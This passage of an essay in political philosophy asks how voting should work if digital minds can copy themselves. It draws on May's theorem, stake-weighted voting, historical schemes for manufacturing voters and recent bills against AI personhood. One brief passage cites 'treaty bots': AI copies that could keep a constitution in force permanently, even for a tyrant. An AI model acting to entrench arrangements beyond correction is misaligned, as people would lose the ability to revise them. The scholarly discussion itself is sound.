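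The all-subjected principle also depends on what it means to be bound by law. If it only means having legal personality, a legislature can bring anything under the principle by making it a legal person, as some legal systems have done with rivers. A legislature could also keep Ada's copies off the register by refusing to recognise them. It is odd for a principle about who should belong to the people to depend on whom the law already recognises. A more demanding version covers only those who can see the law's authority as legitimate, which takes moral judgement. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg were unsure that AI would ever have moral judgement. Four years later, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar found strong evidence that language models can analyse moral questions, but thought they acted on their answers too inconsistently.

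Ada's copies qualify under every version of both principles that does not depend on legal recognition, so each should have a vote. But the other residents have no grounds under either principle to complain about Ada, because both include everyone a decision affects or binds, however they came to be there. Someone who creates 100 people in the town therefore also creates 100 voters.

### May's theorem

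These arguments are all about who should be on the list of voters. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem about how to count votes once the list is settled. In his theorem, voters choose between two options, *x* and *y*, or abstain. May set four conditions for the rule that turns their votes into a decision.

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
- The result stays the same if any two voters swap ballots (anonymity).
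- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If *x* is winning or tied and one voter moves towards *x*, then *x* wins (positive responsiveness).

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If the totals are equal, the result must be a tie, because switching every vote would leave the totals unchanged but would have to reverse any winner. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote for *x* makes *x* win, and that further votes for *x* cannot undo this.

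May's anonymity condition rules out plural voting. Suppose Ada supports a proposal, 100 residents oppose it and the other 99 abstain. If the law gave Ada 101 votes, the proposal would pass, but it would fail if she swapped ballots with an opponent, which violates anonymity. If Ada instead makes 100 copies who vote with her, with one vote each, the proposal passes by the same 101 votes to 100, and the rule meets all of May's conditions. May's theorem takes the list of voters as given, so the copies simply count as 100 additional voters.

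No counting rule can stop copies from changing results without giving up majority rule. Under any rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike, one vote on each side is a tie. If adding copies who vote like the original must never change a result, then 101 votes to one is also a tie, and so is every other vote that is not unanimous. Anyone who wants the number of votes on each side to matter therefore has to control who can register to vote.

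### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), reject the idea that democracy means equal power. They think that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. In a vote between options *x* and *y*, they give voter *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

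where *I*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well *i*'s interests fare under *x*. The function *f* is concave, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

In a simple example without *f*, ten people vote on a factory that would give six of them one unit each and take three units from each of the other four. The factory wins by six to four under equal votes but loses by twelve to six under weighted votes. If everyone votes for their own interests, weighted voting always selects the option with the higher total of *f*, because the weights on each side add up to what that side stands to gain. The vote is still necessary because the weights measure how much each person has at stake, not which option would be better for them.

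Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that political power is already distributed unequally. If democracy required equal power for all, everybody on earth would vote on every important question. Instead, people who live elsewhere have no vote in a town's decisions, which roughly matches their stake in them. Christiano bases his argument for equal power on equal consideration of interests, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this principle seems to require more power for people with more at stake. They reject Mill's proposal to give more knowledgeable people extra votes, because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to speak for other people's interests.

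They accept equal votes in general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Ada's copies live ordinary lives in the same town, so each would have about the same weight as anyone else. Their weight might differ on particular questions. A digital mind has little at stake in a hospital for human bodies, but a vote on rationing electricity could decide whether it goes on living.

The principle faces a much more serious problem with minds that have unusually large interests. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run thousands of times faster than human ones. A mind running 1,000 times faster would live through 4,000 subjective years in a four-year parliamentary term. If its stake grew in proportion, it would outweigh 999 human voters without copying itself. Under such a rule, people could create votes by enlarging stakes instead of adding voters.

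Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal is partly protected against this. They argue that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power, and they tie stakes to human flourishing and a conception of social justice. That would deny extra power to a mind whose only claim to it was a strong desire to win, instilled by its maker. The concave *f* also helps, as the following example shows using the square root for *f*.

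| Voter | Interests if their side loses | Interests if it wins | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Thriving digital mind | 10,000 | 10,201 | 201 | 1 |
| Miserable digital mind | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The thriving mind gains 40 times as much as the human being but has no more weight. The last row is alarming because a mind at the bottom of the scale has the same weight with a gain of only one unit. A maker who wanted votes cheaply would therefore do best to build minds that suffer unless their side wins. The principle would need a separate ban on creating such minds. Bostrom and Shulman propose avoiding the creation of any mind likely to be miserable, even one that would approve of its own creation.

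Officials would also struggle to measure how much each voter has at stake. In the standard theory of choice, multiplying the strength of all a being's preferences by a thousand does not change its behaviour, so officials could not use behaviour to compare its stakes with another's. One could scale everyone's preferences to give each being equal influence, but Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind. Among voters above some threshold of complexity, this scaling would come close to giving each one vote, and would again reward copying.

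Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want votes weighted by how much a decision affects each person, but they raise serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method. They base their own criterion on personal autonomy. If they are right to do so, a capacity for enormous pleasure would presumably add little to a mind's weight. Rawls would have gone further, since he held that the strength of people's wants does not settle the weight of their claims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take him to mean that a state should not inspect its citizens' inner lives. This seems to me too strong for decisions that affect only a few people, whose stakes are often obvious. But it is a good reason not to let the measurement of stakes decide general elections, especially once people can build minds to score well on it.

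Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish legitimate influence, which works by giving people reasons, from manipulation, threats and bribes. They would ideally count the illegitimate kinds of influence as part of a person's power, so Ada's control over obedient copies would count against her own share, though they admit that nobody knows how to calculate this. They also argue that people who cannot yet judge for themselves should have their interests represented, but that parents should not get extra votes for their children, because the whole electorate can represent children's long-term interests. By the same reasoning, someone who made digital minds that were not yet competent to vote should not get to vote on their behalf.

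### Does it matter how a voter came to exist?

Under Shulman and Bostrom's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. The other residents may feel that Ada's copies are different because she made them on purpose, but under this principle that does not change the copies' moral status. Similarly, if a couple had a child in the hope of one day swinging a local election, nobody would think the child should be denied a vote as an adult.

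In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad argue that rational agents with the abilities of an ordinary adult have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them. Their example is Emma, an imaginary brain emulation who has those abilities and must live under the same sort of legal, political and economic rules as an ordinary adult, but has no effective part in making them. She cannot vote, own property or make binding contracts. The company that made her does not let her form or express political views, because it wants a product that offends none of its customers.

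They also treat copies of Emma as distinct people, and observe that generosity to one person cannot make up for wronging another. This counts against making separate copies share a vote, since Ada's keeping her full political rights would not compensate a copy who had lost hers.

However, a vote would not fully right the wrong done to Emma. When she begins to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. If she then had a vote, she would probably cast it as the company wished. Bradley and Saad count brainwashing as a separate wrong, and in politics it also wrongs other voters. Equal standing is a reason to give each separate copy a vote, but it is also a reason to object when anyone gains control over others by making voters. Both reasons apply to a copy who is a separate person and reliably obedient, and the arguments from equal standing provide no way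 to decide between them.

Bostrom and Shulman leave room for unequal treatment in such cases. They write that beings with equal moral status need not be treated alike in every respect. A hospital might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient rather than an older one of equal status, because the younger patient would benefit longer. The law may also have practical reasons to distinguish between equals. Their example is illegal mass copying, where the law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive to make them and to reduce the damage.

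This would burden the copies for something their maker did. Courts have faced a similar question about children born outside marriage. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana rule that ranked some of these children behind others in claims for compensation for their father's death. The Court wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth", and that penalising the child was an ineffectual and unjust way to deter the parent.

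Only part of that reasoning applies to copies. Few parents think about compensation law when they conceive a child, so the penalty deterred few, if any. But someone who makes copies mainly for their votes would have little reason to make copies that can't vote, so withholding the vote might be a very effective deterrent. It would still be as unfair to the copies as the Louisiana rule was to the children. Bostrom and Shulman may be right that the danger can sometimes justify withholding votes, but the justification is weaker for copies who have since become independent, because their votes no longer serve their maker.

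A limit on copying would avoid this unfairness, because a copy that was never made cannot lose standing. It would still restrict Ada, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a similar restriction on human beings would infringe their reproductive liberty. A town would also still have to decide what to do if somebody had already broken the limit.

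## How do proposals for digital voters compare with the historical schemes?

Most proposals for digital voters are only a sentence or two long. They are meant to avoid a rule of "one AI instance, one vote", which would give most of the power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

In *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 discussion on the web forum Less Wrong, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked for suggestions about democracy among "ems", human minds that run as software. Commenters made several early proposals and criticized each other's. Most of these proposals resemble something a parliament or a company has already tried.

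### One vote shared among the copies

A commenter in *Ideas wanted* described a fuller version of Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that creators share a vote with their copies. Everyone who has a vote today would keep it, and anyone who made a copy, "electronic or flesh", would divide their voting power with it. Total voting power would never change, so if copies start out with their original's opinions, copying alone could not change a result.

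The closest precedents are limits on one owner's votes, such as the English rule of 1695–6 that no house could carry more than one vote. Such limits work only if officials know who is behind each voter, and critics say Fenwick Island's officials cannot find this out. A rule that copies must share a vote would need a reliable record of who copied whom, because a copy with no known original could claim a whole vote.

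The commenter's rule would also create new inequalities, for example if Ada, the digital mind in the imaginary town, made three copies of herself one after another and split her remaining vote equally with each new one.

| | Ada | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1 | | | |
| After one copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| After two copies | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| After three copies | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

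The first copy has four times the vote of the third only because Ada made her earlier. Dividing the vote equally among the whole group would remove that gap, but a copy who had lived apart for years would lose part of her vote whenever another member copied herself.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that several instances of an AI might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, because they could resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self. This argument is fairly convincing just after the copies are made, but less so once they have diverged.

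A stranger idea from the 2013 discussion would also remove the gain from copying. Each conscious being would contribute some of its memories to an artificial representative, and duplicate memories would count once. This is close to Robert Inglis's defence of the unreformed House of Commons and has the same weakness, because contributors could not vote out a representative that ignored their memories.

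### Waiting periods and tests of opinion

Another commenter proposed giving copies the vote only after they had time to diverge from the original, much as children wait 18 years. The waiting periods for honorary freemen and East India shareholders stopped some last-minute creation of voters, but people who planned ahead started sooner. Commenters in *Ideas wanted* raised the worse problem that makers could design ems not to diverge at all. One replied that a delay would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards.

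Parliament could also assume that a genuine freeman would live long enough to vote. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure might lead owners to delete "obsolete" minds very often and replace them with newer ones. If most digital minds lived for less than a year, a twelve-month wait would prevent most of them from ever voting, however independent they were. The speed of digital minds also makes it harder to choose the right delay. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, and would experience a wait of 18 calendar years as 18,000 years.

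Another suggestion was to give copies the vote once they showed that they shared the rest of the population's values. Like the literacy tests of the American South, this test would be easy for officials to abuse, and it would let them exclude people for their opinions. One commenter pointed out that a program hostile to those values might still pass. A second commenter considered requiring copies to differ from their originals so that they would vote differently. He thought this was little better than a government abolishing voting and setting policy itself, and the same objection applies to the values test.

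### Penalties for illegal copying

Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies resembles the Acts against faggot votes. Motives were hard to prove under those Acts. Ireland's 1829 law avoided that problem only by excluding independent farmers along with obedient ones. A law against copied voters could have the same fault if it excluded every unlicensed copy, including those who no longer agreed with their maker.

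One proposal in *Ideas wanted* closely matches the Act of 1711–12, which let a servant keep the field that his landlord had lent him for polling day. Under the proposal, an illegal copy would take over its maker's property and legal rights. A critic answered that an em about to copy itself has no reason to care which of the two ends up with the property. Another asked what would happen if someone made 100 copies, since each might then have too little to live on. The proposal would better deter a human from ordering copies of another mind, though its author admitted that it would not help if that mind was servile, because the copy might use its new wealth as its maker wished.

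Officials would first have to find the copies. Neighbours could spot a false freeholder from the names in an eighteenth-century poll book, but they could not identify digital minds running in a data centre. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to monitor any computer that can house digital minds, including private ones. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. Even with that safeguard, the monitoring would be far more intrusive than a poll book.

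### Votes in proportion to speed

A commenter in 2013 asked whether an em running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would feel like 40 years to it. Someone replied that if ems could buy speed, weighting votes by speed would roughly mean "more power to rich people".

The costs support that reply. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, whose work on ems prompted the 2013 discussion, that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware until speeds were well above human ones. If a mind running at *s* times human speed has *s* votes and needs hardware *h*, then

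*h* ≈ *k* × *s*, so votes = *s* ≈ *h*/*k*

where *k* is the hardware needed for one mind at human speed. Votes by speed are therefore close to votes by hardware, which is a kind of property. Ten copies at human speed would have ten votes between them and cost about as much as one mind at ten times that speed, so copying would gain nothing, just as splitting stock gains nothing when votes are strictly proportional to it.

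Prussia's three-class franchise ended up favouring industrialists rather than conservatives, which suggests that tying votes to hardware could also benefit an unintended group, since the people who designed the scheme could not know who would own most of the computers a few decades later. Weighting votes by hardware would be easier to defend in a body that only allocated computing time, as weighting votes by land value was in a California water district.

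### Seats reserved for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether humans could keep special rights and privileges after digital minds outnumber them. They compare this with protecting minorities whose support is expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled and the British Royal Family. They do not propose a voting rule to do this, but reserving seats for humans would be a simple one.

Letting humans and digital minds each elect half of a legislature's members would be malapportionment, with kinds of mind in place of districts. If everyone voted and there were 99 digital minds for every human, a human vote would have 99 times the weight of a digital one, more than twice the widest gap between Alabama's old Senate districts. As in Alabama, the gap would widen as the larger group grew, even if the law stayed the same.

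Humans might need much less than half of the seats to be secure. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could create so much wealth that humans would do very well with 0.01 per cent of all resources. Letting humans block laws that took away that share would be easier to justify than letting them govern everyone else. Mill similarly wanted each class to be able to protect itself without ruling the others.

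A settlement with digital minds could be even harder to undo than the US Senate's concession to small states. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, and say that exact copies of these AIs could keep a constitution in force permanently, whether it protected minority rights or a tyrant. They advise against making too many permanent choices early.

Shulman and Bostrom raise another way to protect humans, which is to create a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether engineering the voters' consent in this way is objectionable. It would manufacture votes on a far larger scale than the creation of Durham's honorary freemen did, though for a purpose that many people would support. Anyone who would let a government create loyal voters to protect humanity needs a reason to forbid it from creating them to protect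 itself.

### Two peoples in one place

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two groups, under something like the principles Rawls proposed for relations between peoples. They also ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution for artificial persons, or an artificial person could opt in to the human one, but say they cannot begin to answer these questions.

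Separate constitutions for humans and digital minds would stop copies from diluting human votes directly, but digital minds would still have to decide how to count one another. Some decisions would also affect both groups, since data centres need electricity and land. If a joint body made those decisions, dividing its seats between the groups would again raise the question of how to count copies.

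Prussia's separate classes of voter shared a parliament, and officials could put men who paid the same tax in different classes. The distinction between humans and digital minds looks clearer, but a human who became a computer emulation would belong to both groups. Some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) noted that the distinction might stop mattering if most humans eventually became emulations.

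Earl Warren distinguished states from counties by their past independence. Digital minds that ran their own institutions and owned their own hardware would similarly have a fair claim to negotiate as a people. If they ran on a company's computers, a separate constitution might give them their own parliament but no control over whether anyone switched it off.

### Where the parallels fail

Most manufactured voters of the past were either people who already existed or companies that existed only on paper. When Parliament cancelled a servant's faggot vote, he still had whatever rights he had before. A copy may be a new person with no other vote, so cancelling that vote could leave the person with no political voice. The closest parallel is the Irish tenants who lost the vote in 1829.

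A population of digital minds could also grow much faster than any earlier population. If 1,000 minds doubled in number every month and had enough hardware, they would number more than a billion within 20 months. Britain took decades to give Manchester its own members of Parliament, and the United States reapportions seats once every ten years. Growth might be slower, however, because whoever makes a copy also has to pay for the computer that runs it.

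The makers of digital minds may be able to choose how their copies think, whereas a landlord had to rely on his tenants' gratitude or fear. A secret ballot could protect a tenant, but it would do much less for a copy if its maker could run a duplicate in private and ask how it meant to vote. Bostrom and Shulman note that large numbers of copies would provide plenty of data for predicting how they behave. They also warn that experiments on one copy could reveal weaknesses that someone could exploit in all of them. A bloc of copies might therefore be easier to assemble than a landlord's following, but a rival who learned how to win over one copy could win over the rest.

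Fines like those for faggot voters might also deter digital minds less. Minds built to sacrifice themselves for a cause would not fear a personal penalty, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to act against the minds' creators or the group's goals instead.

Old voting weights usually protected a powerful minority from people who already lived under its laws. Victorian landowners, for example, could not choose how many labourers there would be. Societies may still be able to decide how many digital minds to create, and on what terms, before any of them can vote, which makes limiting their creation a real alternative to limiting their votes. But digital minds will not have consented to a bargain that humans made before creating them, which is a more serious version of the problem with Colorado's vote for unequal districts.

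### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators want to settle the matter now by ruling out legal personhood for AI, declaring that AI is not conscious, or both. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that a dozen states have considered such bills, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted them by September 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but it had not been enacted by September. A Democratic legislator in Kentucky was introducing another that month (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

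Idaho's first bill covered rivers, animals and objects as well as AI. Newer bills focus on AI and are more detailed. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare all AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from being anyone's spouse. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, lists religious belief, child safety and human responsibility for harm as the main motives. Many of the bills have nearly identical wording, and they have met almost no organised opposition.

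These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal rights. Their main purpose is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it argues that these laws close the question permanently. But the excluded minds, like labourers before 1832, would have no vote to help them seek repeal. A constitutional ban would be harder to undo. Delaware's proposed amendment to let only natural persons vote would presumably exclude digital minds as well as companies.

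AI Frontiers favours narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting. Without that ban, one company could create very many voters. It also suggests that voting might teach AI agents to respect civic duties, much as Mill hoped it would teach labourers. Hoel and Aguirre oppose any form of personhood for today's most advanced AI systems, partly because these systems behave more like swarms than individuals. A ban on voting alone would deal with copied votes just as well as a ban on personhood, and legislators could still decide separately whether an AI system may own property or answer for harm in court.

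### What experts expect the public to think

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems with subjective experience. For the questions about public opinion, they asked participants to assume the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and to predict what citizens would think ten years later.

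| Citizens who would | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Want them to have civil rights as well | 30% |

About 50 people answered each of these questions, and they disagreed widely. Only a tenth expected majority support for civil rights. The survey's example of a civil right was self-ownership, not voting, and support for votes might well be lower. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

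The same experts expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. If both forecasts were right, most citizens would still oppose civil rights for a very large population whose interests mattered.

Some of the survey's participants thought developers might train digital minds not to ask for rights, which would remove the kind of pressure that often won poor men the vote. The digital minds' silence would then be weak evidence that they had no claim to a vote.
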